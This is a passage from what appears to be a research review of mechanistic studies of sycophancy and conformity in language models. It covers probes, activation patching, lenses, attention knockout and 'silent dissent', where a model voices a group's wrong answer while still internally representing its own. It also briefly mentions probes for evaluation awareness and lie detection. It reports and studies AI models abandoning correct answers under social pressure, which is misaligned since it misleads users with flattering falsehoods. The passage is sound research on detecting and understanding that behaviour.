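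An acute angle is a weak standard for similarity, since it can be anything from 0 to 90 degrees, and the paper gives no cosine values. In InternLM3-8B, the user's pressure moved the state mainly along one axis of the plot and the group's pressure mainly along the other, so the two directions look closer to perpendicular than parallel. A two-dimensional projection can also make directions seem more alike than they are. Both kinds of prompt asserted a wrong answer, so some of the shared movement may come from the assertion itself, regardless of who made it.

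The behavioural evidence is somewhat better. Across 15 models, those that gave way more often to a single user also tended to give way more often to a group (correlation about 0.56). Susceptibility to a user therefore accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in susceptibility to a group, so the two could have both shared and separate causes.

### When a majority backs an instruction

Consensus can also support an instruction instead of an answer. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In four kinds of framing, one instruction had more standing because it came from the system prompt rather than the user, a chief executive rather than an intern, the journal *Nature* rather than a personal blog, or a majority rather than a minority. A typical majority framing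 was that over 90 per cent of surveyed professionals followed the instructed practice. Combining these framings with five types of instruction produced 120,000 prompts.

Zeng labelled each prompt by whether the model then obeyed the instruction with more standing, the other one or neither. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted this outcome with an AUC above 0.89 at every layer. Performance rose quickly up to about layer 10. It was higher and rose earlier for conflicts between the system prompt and the user than for the social framings.

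These AUC values are less impressive than they look because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into a single score, which a classifier can raise just by giving higher probabilities to more common outcomes. If the outcomes occurred 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, a classifier that ignored the model's state and always gave those three probabilities would score 0.80. The baseline is therefore well above 0.5, and it varies between framings because the model obeys some much more often than others.

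Zeng then compared the weights of the probes trained to predict whether a model would obey the instruction with more standing. At layer 12, the cosines between the probes for the three social framings were 0.10 to 0.13, while those between the social probes and the system prompt probe were −0.02 to 0.03. The social cues seem to have something in common, since 0.10 is several times what random directions would give. But the majority probe's direction is still almost perpendicular to those for the chief executive and *Nature*, which is hard to reconcile with one general direction for social pressure.

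A separate measurement, made without a probe, suggests that conflict is harder to detect inside the model when a majority backs one side. Zeng added up how much each instruction's tokens raised or lowered the score of the model's first output token through attention, and counted a conflict as detected if one instruction raised the score and the other lowered it. This happened in 25.61 per cent of prompts that set the system against the user, but in only 16.42 per cent of those that set a majority against a minority. When a conflict was detected, the majority's instruction won against the minority's 71.74 per cent of the time, and the system's instruction won against the user's 10.92 per cent of the time.

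A stated majority may make the two instructions compete less, so that the model follows the majority without registering much opposition. However, "detection" here means only that two sums have opposite signs. The sums leave out the feed-forward layers, and the first word of a reply often reveals little about its length. The result suggests that the model processes the two kinds of conflict differently, but it does not show that the model fails to register disagreement within a group.

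### Sycophancy in the attention heads

Probes for sycophancy have been much more accurate. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions. After each answer, the user replied that it didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. The researchers used probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept one. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate at layer 15, and one on the feed-forward output reached 97.3 per cent around layer 10. Probes on individual attention heads were highly accurate for only a few heads in the middle layers.

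During the second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes directed most of their attention to the user's objection and to the model's own apologetic phrases. The heads with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Attention to the objection is a plausible route for its influence on the answer, since earlier tokens affect later ones through attention.

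The apologies also raise a doubt about the 99.6 per cent. Genadi and colleagues illustrate the two classes with two conversations that have the same question, first answer and objection. The model then apologises and changes its answer in one, and politely disagrees in the other. Because the conversations are identical until that reply, only states recorded during or after it could distinguish them. A probe could do so by detecting the apology, which would be much easier than predicting from the objection alone that the model is about to give way.

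Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with one that earlier researchers had found for truthful answers. The average cosine across heads was −0.22, and about a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both. The direction for giving way to a user therefore differs from the reverse of the truthful direction, which would give a cosine near −1. All the pressure in this experiment came from one user, so it is unknown whether the same heads respond to a group's answers.

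### Information that the model holds but hardly uses

A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains information, but not that the model uses it to choose an answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested presence and use separately. They used three models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and 2,400 questions, divided equally between knowledge, moral judgment and safety. In their main experiments, three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's responses and answered again over several rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

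To study the effect of a peer's standing, they used a shorter script. The prompt contained the question, the model's own earlier response and one response from a peer who disagreed. A note in brackets described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They measured how the note changed the model's preference between the two answers:

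$$m = \log p(\text{peer's answer}) - \log p(\text{own earlier answer})$$

An increase of 0.69 in $m$ doubles the odds of the peer's answer relative to the model's own.

Batra and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from Qwen3.5-9B's internal states on half of the questions. On the other half, this direction distinguished professors from ordinary people fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85 at the best layer. However, the model's answers hardly depended on this information.

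| Model | Change in $m$, professor instead of ordinary person | Change in $m$, strong instead of poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.077 | 0.560 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.011 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.793 | 1.905 |

In Qwen, the title of professor raised the odds of the peer's answer by about 8 per cent, while a strong record raised them by about 75 per cent. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This is sensible if the task is to find the right answer, because a record on similar questions is better evidence of reliability than a title.

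A track record might also have a larger effect because it changes the internal state more. Batra and colleagues therefore scaled the changes made by the two descriptions to the same size and copied each into another run at the last layer. The record still had about four times the effect of status in Qwen, 14 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma. Without the scaling, this test would add little, because copying a state at the last layer largely reproduces the change in output that they had already measured.

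The gap between how well a probe can read status and how much status affects the answer is clearest in Qwen, the only model for which the paper reports how readable status was. In Gemma, status more than doubled the odds of the peer's answer, so it evidently does affect that model's answers. The experiment shows that a readable cue can have little effect. It doesn't show that the more influential cue is less readable, because the paper gives no comparable AUROC for track record.

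Genadi and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. Their feed-forward probes were accurate, but steering with the probe directions gave poor control over the model's answers.

### A probe that recognised the question

A more basic failure occurs when a probe predicts the right label for the wrong reason. *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, an informal replication by haliseker, gives a clear example. Two small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 answered 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no. A user then stated the opposite opinion and asked again. The pressure came from one person rather than a group, but the same problem could affect any probe for conformity.

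A linear probe predicted whether a model would change its answer with an AUC of 0.788. A predictor given only the identity of the dilemma reached 0.783. Models almost always changed their answers on some dilemmas and never did on others, so the probe could succeed by recognising the dilemma.

A probe can score well just by identifying the dilemma. Suppose a model faces dilemmas A and B ten times each, and changes its answer nine times on A and once on B. A probe that gives every run of A the same high score and every run of B the same low one has an AUC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish the run of A in which the model kept its answer from the other nine.

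To remove the shortcut, haliseker subtracted each dilemma's average state from every state for that dilemma. This left only the differences between runs of the same dilemma. The probe's AUC fell to 0.54, barely above chance. A non-linear classifier reached 0.672 on dilemmas not used in training, so the states may contain a weak signal that a linear probe misses.

Subtracting each dilemma's average may remove too much. The models changed their answers most often on dilemmas where they had been inconsistent without any pressure. If the internal state represents that uncertainty, it is a real cause of the changed answers, and the subtraction discards it along with the irrelevant details. Repeated runs of the same dilemma also produced almost identical states at the end of the prompt, with cosine similarities above 0.999. Most of the difference between outcomes came later, from random sampling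 as the model wrote out its reasoning. A probe at the end of that reasoning scored 0.702, compared with 0.571 at the end of the prompt.

Batra and colleagues found that peers can influence a model's answer earlier than this. They forced a model to answer right after it read its peers' responses, before it wrote any reasoning. When an answer later changed in a debate, the forced answer already matched the final one in 48.5 to 65.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the model reconsidered alone, the figure was 12.6 to 35.4 per cent. Where to place a probe therefore depends on the kind of model and the kind of pressure.

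The question-recognition problem may also affect a detector that Kumarappan and Mujoo propose as an early warning of conformity. They trained it to predict from the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B whether the model would conform. On prompts with named peers only, its AUC was 0.821 at layer 13. Pooling four prompt formats raised it to 0.925. But conformity rates in the four formats ranged from about 76 to 98 per cent, so a detector that recognised only the format would have an AUC of about 0.75 on the pooled data. Each question also appeared in all four formats, and they do not report keeping its four versions together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The pooled detector could therefore have been trained on a test question in another format, so the improvement over 0.821 may not reflect better detection of conformity.

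In other cases, a classifier does well because of how its inputs are defined. Zhang and Chen used two numbers to predict whether a model would give way: the rise in the wrong answer's score under pressure, and the right answer's lead without pressure. A straight line separated the outcomes with 73 to 90 per cent accuracy, which they present as evidence that giving way follows a deterministic rule. But a model gives the wrong answer when that answer's score overtakes the right answer's. If pressure left the right answer's score unchanged, the two numbers would predict the outcome perfectly by arithmetic alone. The errors mostly reflect how far pressure also moves the right answer's score.

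### Checks for a sound probe

These failures suggest a minimum standard for probes of conformity. All versions of a question should be together in either the training data or the test data. The probe should predict which runs of the same question end in conformity, or at least do better than a classifier given only the question and the prompt format.

Simple baselines of this kind are easy to build. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which looks for signs that a model can tell a test from real use, compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions at the same layer. For conformity, a useful baseline would use the number of peers, the letter they named and whose turn contained their answers.

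Another check is to train the probe on random labels, because a flexible probe can learn almost any labelling. If accuracy on random labels is nearly as high as on the real ones, the probe's own capacity explains the result. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to find out whether a model saw test questions during training, requires this control and a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of text.

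Researchers should also record the model's state at more than one token position. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token of the prompt worked in the middle and later layers of five models but stayed near chance in most layers of a sixth, Nemotron3-49B. Such a failure shows only that a linear probe cannot find the information at that point, since the information may be elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

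Text visible in the prompt can make a model's internal state look more informative than it is. *Silent Dissent* (2026) measured how strongly models still represented their original reasoning after giving in to a majority. Hiding the model's earlier answer from the conversation lowered this measure by 0.44 in Qwen3.5-4B, so part of the apparent memory of the original reasoning came from text the model could still read.

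A probe should also work in situations that separate its target from whatever usually accompanies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied existing probes for false statements to models playing a character who contradicts the facts. Most scored between 0.86 and 0.94, but many did much worse on a variant of the test, and some fell below chance. The results suggest that some of these probes did not distinguish truth from compliance, which is a particular danger for research on conformity. A new probe, trained to avoid such shortcuts, scored perfectly on all three datasets designed to expose them.

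Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the model's internal state contains the information. To find out whether that information affects the answer, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes.

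## Where in the network does the group's answer take over?

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. A researcher gives the model the same question with and without the peers' answers, copies the state at one layer from the run without peers into the run with them, and checks whether the right answer returns. Repeating this at other layers shows how deep in the network the group's influence enters.

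### One question, two runs

Take the Kant question, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly with D until three peers argue for A. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a procedure with four steps:

1. Run the model on the question alone and save its state after every layer at the final position, just before the answer letter.
2. Run it again with the peers' arguments in the prompt.
3. During this second run, replace the state at the final position after one chosen layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
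4. Record the probability of D, then repeat with a different layer.

Suppose D has a probability of 0.95 alone and 0.15 with the peers, and a patch at layer 16 raises it to 0.85. The patch has restored 0.70 of a gap of 0.80, or 87.5 per cent. In general, if $p$ is the probability of the correct letter and $\ell$ the patched layer,

$$\text{share restored}(\ell) = \frac{p_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - p_{\text{with peers}}}{p_{\text{alone}} - p_{\text{with peers}}}$$

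The patch changes only one position, so later layers can still bring in information through attention from the peers' arguments in the prompt. If an early patch restores nothing, the group's influence must reach the final position after that layer. If a patch at a middle layer restores nearly everything, later layers add little influence. The group's influence therefore reaches the final position over the layers where the restored share rises.

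A high share at the last layers means little on its own, because copying the state there largely copies the answer.

Over 400 humanities questions with three named peers in the user's turn, the gap averaged 0.764.

| Layer patched (of 32) | Rise in probability of the correct letter | Share of the gap restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | No detectable effect | 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38 |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87 |
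| 18 and above | about 0.74 | 96.8 |

The group's influence reaches the final position almost entirely between layers 12 and 18. The start is fairly sharp, since the confidence intervals for layers 12 and 14 do not overlap. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern on 200 science and mathematics questions. On 43 computer science questions, a patch at layer 25 restored 92.3 per cent of the gap.

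They also repeated the sweep with zero to four wrong peers out of four, placing the arguments either in the user's turn or in the model's own turns. Wherever the peers lowered the probability of the correct answer, patches restored it over the same layers. The number of wrong peers and the placement of their arguments therefore seem to change the strength of the influence, but not the layers where it takes effect.

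A test with a dissenter gives evidence for the same layers. On 50 questions, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.176 when three peers were wrong and 0.842 when one of the three was right. Copying the state at layers 14 to 18 from the run with a dissenter into the unanimous run raised the probability to 0.599. The reverse patch at those layers lowered it from 0.842 to 0.595, but made almost no difference at layers 10 to 12. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the dissenter protects these later layers from the group. However, the copied state already favoured the right answer, so copying it would have helped no matter how the dissenter had worked. The test is therefore better evidence of where the group's influence acts than of how a dissenter counters it.

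All these measurements use the forced prefix. The sweep does not cover models that reason in writing first, which can also draw on their own text when they answer.

### When the wrong letter becomes readable

The logit lens needs no second run. A model normally converts only its final state into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state $x_\ell$ after an earlier layer:

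$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{norm}(x_\ell))$$

Here $\text{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling before its output, and $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the weights that turn a state into word scores. The result shows which word would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually compare only the scores of the answer letters.

With three named peers, the wrong letter overtook the right one at layer 17. Patches already had an effect at layer 14, so for a few layers the state contains something that helps determine the answer but does not yet show up as a letter in the lens.

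*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the same delay in the same model when a single user wrote "I believe the answer is (B)". With or without the user's opinion, the logit lens showed a probability close to 25 per cent for each of the four letters up to layer 16. From layer 17, the correct letter rose in the run without the opinion, and the user's letter rose in the run with it. The logit lens therefore gives no sign that the right answer leads at this position before the wrong one displaces it. The right answer could still be present in a form that the logit lens misses, which is one reason for using the Jacobian lens.

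Their patching experiment included a control that Kumarappan and Mujoo's lacked. In the control prompt, nobody stated an opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model had a good reason to change its letter. Patching the original run into this one had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. When the prompt contained the user's opinion, patching began to have an effect at about layer 12.

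From layer 17 on, a patch can change the answer letter regardless of why the runs differ. Between layers 12 and 16, it works only when there is an opinion to undo. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model first registers the opinion and then retrieves an answer biased by it. Group pressure probably works in a similar order, since patches at layer 16 already restored 87 per cent of the gap Kumarappan and Mujoo measured.

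The crossover at layer 17 is an imprecise measure of where answers change. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried 16 versions of the prompt. By layer 17, the wrong letter was ahead in all nine versions with a conformity rate above 70 per cent, and in none of the seven with a rate below 47 per cent. This is to be expected because the measurement is an average over questions, and the wrong letter can hardly lead on average if most answers stay correct. A late crossover could therefore mean that fewer answers changed rather than that they changed at a deeper layer.

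In their tests with a single insistent user, for example, the crossover came at layer 27 on humanities questions, where 44 per cent of answers changed, and at layer 16 on questions that required calculation, where 65.5 per cent changed. Patching on 50 of the calculation questions again had most of its effect between layers 14 and 18.

### The late-layer account of user opinions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, place the change later in the network. They tested seven models on MMLU. A user stated a wrong answer before each question, and the models agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average. They then examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct layer by layer.

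Their main measure, the Decision Score, starts from the scores $l_A$ to $l_D$ that the logit lens gives the four letters. For each letter $x$,

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - \min(l_A, l_B, l_C, l_D)}{\max(l_A, l_B, l_C, l_D) - \min(l_A, l_B, l_C, l_D) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the letters score 12, 14, 10 and 11, then A gets 0.5, B gets 1, C gets 0 and D gets 0.25. Scores of 10.02, 10.04, 10.00 and 10.01 would give practically the same result, so the measure shows the order of preference but not its strength.

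In Llama, the runs with and without the user's opinion separated at layers 16 to 19, and the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19. Wang and colleagues also compared the lens's output distributions in the two runs, using the same kind of divergence as the song experiment. The distributions hardly differed until the last part of the network, where they diverged sharply. The researchers concluded that the model's preference shifts first and a deeper change in its representations follows.

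They patched only the layer where the divergence peaked. They report this peak at layer 23 in one part of the paper and layer 32 in another, and they patched layer 32, the model's last. Agreement with the user fell by 36 per cent when they copied in the state from the run without an opinion. A patch at the last layer confirms that the final state determines the answer, but it does not show where in the network the opinion began to affect the answer.

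Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the difference between Wang and colleagues' result and their own to the task, contrasting a single user's opinion with factual pressure from several models. The task may contribute, since Wang and colleagues' agreement rate covers all questions, including those the model got wrong on its own, while Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions the model was confident about. But both used factual questions from MMLU, and the layers reported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct depend more on the measure than on who applies the pressure.

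| Study | Pressure | Measure | Layers where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One user | Patching at each layer | From about 12 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three peers | Patching at each layer | 14 to 18 |
| Chen and colleagues | One user | Logit lens | From 17 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three peers | Logit lens | 17 |
| Wang and colleagues | One user | Decision Score | 16 to 19 |
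| Wang and colleagues | One user | Divergence of outputs | Final layers |

The Decision Score and the divergence both rely on the logit lens, so neither can detect an influence before it takes the form of an output word. The divergence can also keep growing after the model has settled on a letter, because it becomes more certain of that choice. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch without social pressure. In Llama, the lens showed extreme divergence in the late layers, while patching showed substantial causal influence earlier.

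Wang and colleagues' data also make the user's role an unlikely explanation. The divergence stayed negligible until about layer 24 even when the prompt reported a professor's belief, which is closer to a peer's answer than the user's own opinion is.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, also support a late takeover. They attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people of varying expertise, and concluded that authority erases the correct answer in a critical late layer. They located this layer with the logit lens and probes, which show where information is readable but not where it enters. The late-layer findings therefore show where the model's changed preference becomes visible, and its cause could be earlier.

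### Attention and the feed-forward blocks

Patching a whole state replaces everything that earlier layers have added to it. To find out which part of a layer is responsible, Kumarappan and Mujoo copied only what its attention added to the residual stream, or only what its feed-forward block added. At layer 14, the attention patch raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.230, while the feed-forward patch changed it by −0.017, indistinguishable from zero. At layer 17, the changes were 0.547 and −0.012.

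Only layers 14 and 17 in the window contributed much themselves. At layer 16, patching the whole state raised the probability of the correct letter by about 0.67, but patching either part of the layer alone slightly lowered it. The gain came from replacing what earlier layers had added to the state.

Attention had to play some role, because the peers' answers can reach the final position only through it. The experiment shows that the feed-forward blocks in these layers do little to amplify the answers' influence once it reaches that position. The patches covered only the final position, so feed-forward blocks could still matter at the peers' own words, where the model processes the peers' claims.

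Kumarappan and Mujoo repeated the analysis on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 358 questions. As before, the effect rose between layers 14 and 18 and levelled off by layer 19 or 20, and attention accounted for it. At layer 30, the patch closed 99.5 per cent of the gap, which is unsurprising so near the output.

Other teams have traced the effect to individual attention heads, but their experiments did not use groups of peers. Chen and colleagues found heads before layer 17 in Llama that affected the answer only when the user had stated an opinion. On questions where the model had always adopted the user's wrong answer, patching four of these heads made it do so only 13.5 per cent of the time.

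These heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it or its letter. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked whether the model was sure. This fits Yao and colleagues' view that following a claim and backing down after an objection are different behaviours.

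Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied persuasive passages and found that one attention head at layer 17 of a Llama-3 model had the largest effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo's attention patch also worked best at that layer. The head copies whichever answer option it attends to, and successful persuasion shifts its attention to the wrong option. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar process, in which the early heads supply a pointer to the user's preferred answer and later heads use it to retrieve that answer.

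The details of the route may differ when peers are involved. Sun and colleagues placed the persuasive passage before the options, so it could alter the options' internal states. Kumarappan and Mujoo placed the peers' lines after the options, where they could not affect those states because tokens cannot attend to later text. The later heads would have to get the wrong letter from the peers' lines or follow a pointer back to the option.

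Short lists of responsible heads may also be incomplete. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that when researchers disable some heads, others can compensate. For one form of sycophancy, disabling all the highest-ranked heads together removed less than 5 per cent of their layer's causal effect.

### Blocking the path from the peers

Batra and colleagues used attention knockout instead of restoring a clean state. They left the peers' messages in the prompt but stopped the model from attending to them. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights with softmax. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one.

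Batra and colleagues again measured influence with the margin $m$, which rises as the model leans towards the peer's answer. They compared three runs, one with the message visible, one with it blocked and one with neutral filler in its place:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{m_{\text{visible}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{visible}} - m_{\text{filler}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 1.0 with the message visible and −1.0 with filler, so the message raises $m$ by 2.0. If blocking lowers $m$ to −0.6, it removes 1.6 of the 2.0, or 80 per cent. The complete version of the test blocked every position after the messages from attending to them, at every layer that has attention.

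| Model | Layers where a block is possible | Share of peer influence removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 132 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 of 42 | 117 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 of 32 | 80 |

A share above 100 per cent means that blocking the message moved the model further from the peer's answer than replacing it with filler did. In the example, a margin of −1.64 would give 132 per cent. Batra and colleagues take such figures to mean only that blocking removed all of the message's influence. The excess probably arises because filler is not the same as no message. Repeated empty sentences may themselves make the model's answer less stable, much as neutral reminders did in Hu and Qu's experiment. Blocking also leaves more attention for the rest of the prompt, including the model's own earlier answer.

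Complete removal in Llama and Gemma was almost inevitable, because all their layers use attention and a message that nothing can attend to should have no effect. The 20 per cent that survived in Qwen is more informative. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 are recurrent and carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. The peers' words enter this summary as the model processes them, and blocking attention cannot remove them.

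The true share that travels through Qwen's recurrent layers could be larger than 20 per cent, because the 80 per cent figure would be too high if blocking overshoots in Qwen as it does in the other two models. Qwen also differs from those models in ways besides its recurrent layers, and three models are too few to isolate the cause.

Batra and colleagues found independent support in a second test, which reused their prompts describing a peer with a strong or poor track record. They copied the internal states at the words of the description from one run to the other. This patch has no effect once later positions already hold the information from the description. At layer 12, it still transferred 24 per cent of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen, but only 3 per cent in Llama, so information about the peer remained at its original position until a later layer in Qwen.

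Batra and colleagues also blocked only the final position from attending to the message, at every layer. This removed just 20 to 30 per cent of the message's influence, so most of it must reach that position indirectly, through the tokens between the messages and the answer.

By layer 12, later positions had taken in nearly all of the description of the peer, yet Kumarappan and Mujoo's sweep in Llama showed no effect of patching the final position until layer 14. The two experiments used different prompts, and the first traced a peer's track record rather than an answer. But together they suggest that the model processes the peers' messages in its early layers and holds the result at intermediate tokens. Layers 14 to 18 would then carry that result to the position that produces the answer, after the model has already taken account of the group.

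### Why layer numbers do not transfer

Developers train each model family separately from random starting weights, so layer 14 need not do the same job in two families. Using the control with exchanged letters, Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins just after layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, 17 in Mistral-7B and 27 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama and Mistral have nearly the same design and 32 layers each, so their close agreement is rather weak evidence of generality. Gemma has 42 layers, and its transition is also later as a proportion of depth, at 64 per cent compared with 50 in Llama.

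The layer where the group's answer appears to take over depends on the criterion, even within one model. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the logit lens crossover in Gemma-2-9B at layer 10, whereas Chen and colleagues could not read an answer in that model before layer 28. Kumarappan and Mujoo's criterion required a lead of only 0.03 over three consecutive layers, which a slight early preference for one letter could satisfy.

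Layer numbers carry over reasonably well from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights. Chen and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using a bare statement that the answer was a particular letter. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Their average effect was more than twice as large in the tuned model, while the heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both. Apparently, pretraining built the route by which a stated answer influences the model, and later training strengthened the early part of that route.

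## Does a model that gives in still represent its own answer?

When a model adopts the group's answer, its last layers must favour that answer, but earlier layers might still contain the answer the model would have given alone, or a step of the reasoning behind it. Social psychologists similarly distinguish public compliance, in which someone goes along with a group without changing their own view, from private acceptance, in which the view changes too. In interviews, Asch found both among the students who yielded.

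### Asking a model in private

The nearest equivalent to a private interview is a separate session in which the peers never see the model's answer. Two such experiments point to opposite conclusions.

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 simulated people in a discussion of a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed it. Across eight models, these opponents sounded neutral or supportive in public 64 to 94 per cent of the time. The prompts also included an instruction to fit in. Without the wording that encouraged conformity, the rates were still 52 to 92 per cent. The experiment shows that models readily play people who hide an assigned opinion, but it provides little evidence about answers that models work out for themselves.

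*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou et al., 2026) used factual questions and assigned no opinions. Ten copies of a model talked for 16 rounds, and three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other seven for their answers in separate calls. These private answers were false in 51.6 per cent of turns, but only 19.7 per cent of the public messages endorsed the false claim. For example, one copy wrote privately that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, but only asked in the chat why others had said Amsterdam.

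The public figure may be too low, because an AI judge labelled the messages and could have missed implicit endorsements. But the private answers were fairly stable, since 86.4 per cent of the false ones stayed false when the researchers asked explicitly for the model's own view.

A private call still includes the peers' messages, which can also influence the answer. Researchers can read the model's activations instead of relying on what it writes, but activations are only a proxy for private acceptance. A model can represent information that it does not use, and researchers have no independent record of its beliefs to check a reading against.

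### An intermediate step that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou used activations to test whether a model that conforms to a group still represents its own answer. They first looked for the model's original answer letter at the point where it stated the group's letter. Their method ranked the original letter first in only about 6 per cent of cases, which might suggest that the group had nearly always persuaded the model.

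A control experiment showed that the method could not support that conclusion. A coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, so the stated and preferred letters were known to differ. The method ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Since it missed every known discrepancy, its failure to find others is not evidence that there were none.

This failure also affects how to interpret earlier work on single users and authorities. Joswin and colleagues saw the correct letter's probability collapse at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B, but a model can still represent the correct answer after its letter becomes unreadable. Results for letters also vary between models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the lean towards the correct answer peaked before the last layers and then weakened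 in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but did not weaken late in Llama-3.1-70B.

Ni and Zou therefore looked for a premise of the answer instead. They used two-hop facts, which require an intermediate step. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model must identify the country as Spain and then recall that its capital is Madrid. Spain is the intermediate entity, or bridge, and it appears nowhere in the conversation.

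The model first completes the statement alone and answers Madrid. Three scripted peers then answer Rome, which is correct for a different question whose bridge is Italy. A moderator asks the model to complete the statement again, and the researchers record its internal state just before it answers. If the model now answers Rome while its state still represents Spain, they call the model a silent dissenter. By "dissent" they mean only that the state represents the premise, not that the model believes it.

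They used only facts for which the model could complete both hops and the whole statement, which made up between 3 and 9 per cent of the collection. For each model, they used one set of facts to choose the layers, types of fact and predictions, then preregistered those choices before collecting any results on the test facts. This prevented them from choosing the layers that looked best in the test results.

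### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were already the final one. This can fail in the earlier layers, because later layers change how the model encodes information. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for the average change:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell))$$

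The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each number of the layer $\ell$ state at position $t$ changes each number of the final state at position $t'$. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. If $J_\ell$ left the state unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and in the final layer the first number favours "Rome" and the second favours "Spain". The logit lens shows Rome. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ turns the state into (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens shows Spain.

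Because the average includes later positions, the lens picks out words that the state tends to make the model write now or later, so it is suited to finding unstated steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected answer for 70 per cent of 50 two-hop prompts, so these directions often affect the answer.

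The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a linear approximation to the model's expected future output, so it can miss effects that depend on context. It is also informative only in part of the network, roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Beyond that range, it mostly shows the next word.

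### What the models still represented

Ni and Zou counted the bridge as present in a layer if the lens ranked it among the top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They averaged this over the chosen layers and subtracted the same average for a control entity, another country or city that the conversation never mentions. If Spain reached the top 100 in seven of eight layers and the control in none, the readout would be 0.875. A readout of 0.85 therefore does not mean that 85 per cent of the models' answers hid a dissenting view.

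| Model | Conformity rate (%) | Original bridge, Jacobian lens | Original bridge, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

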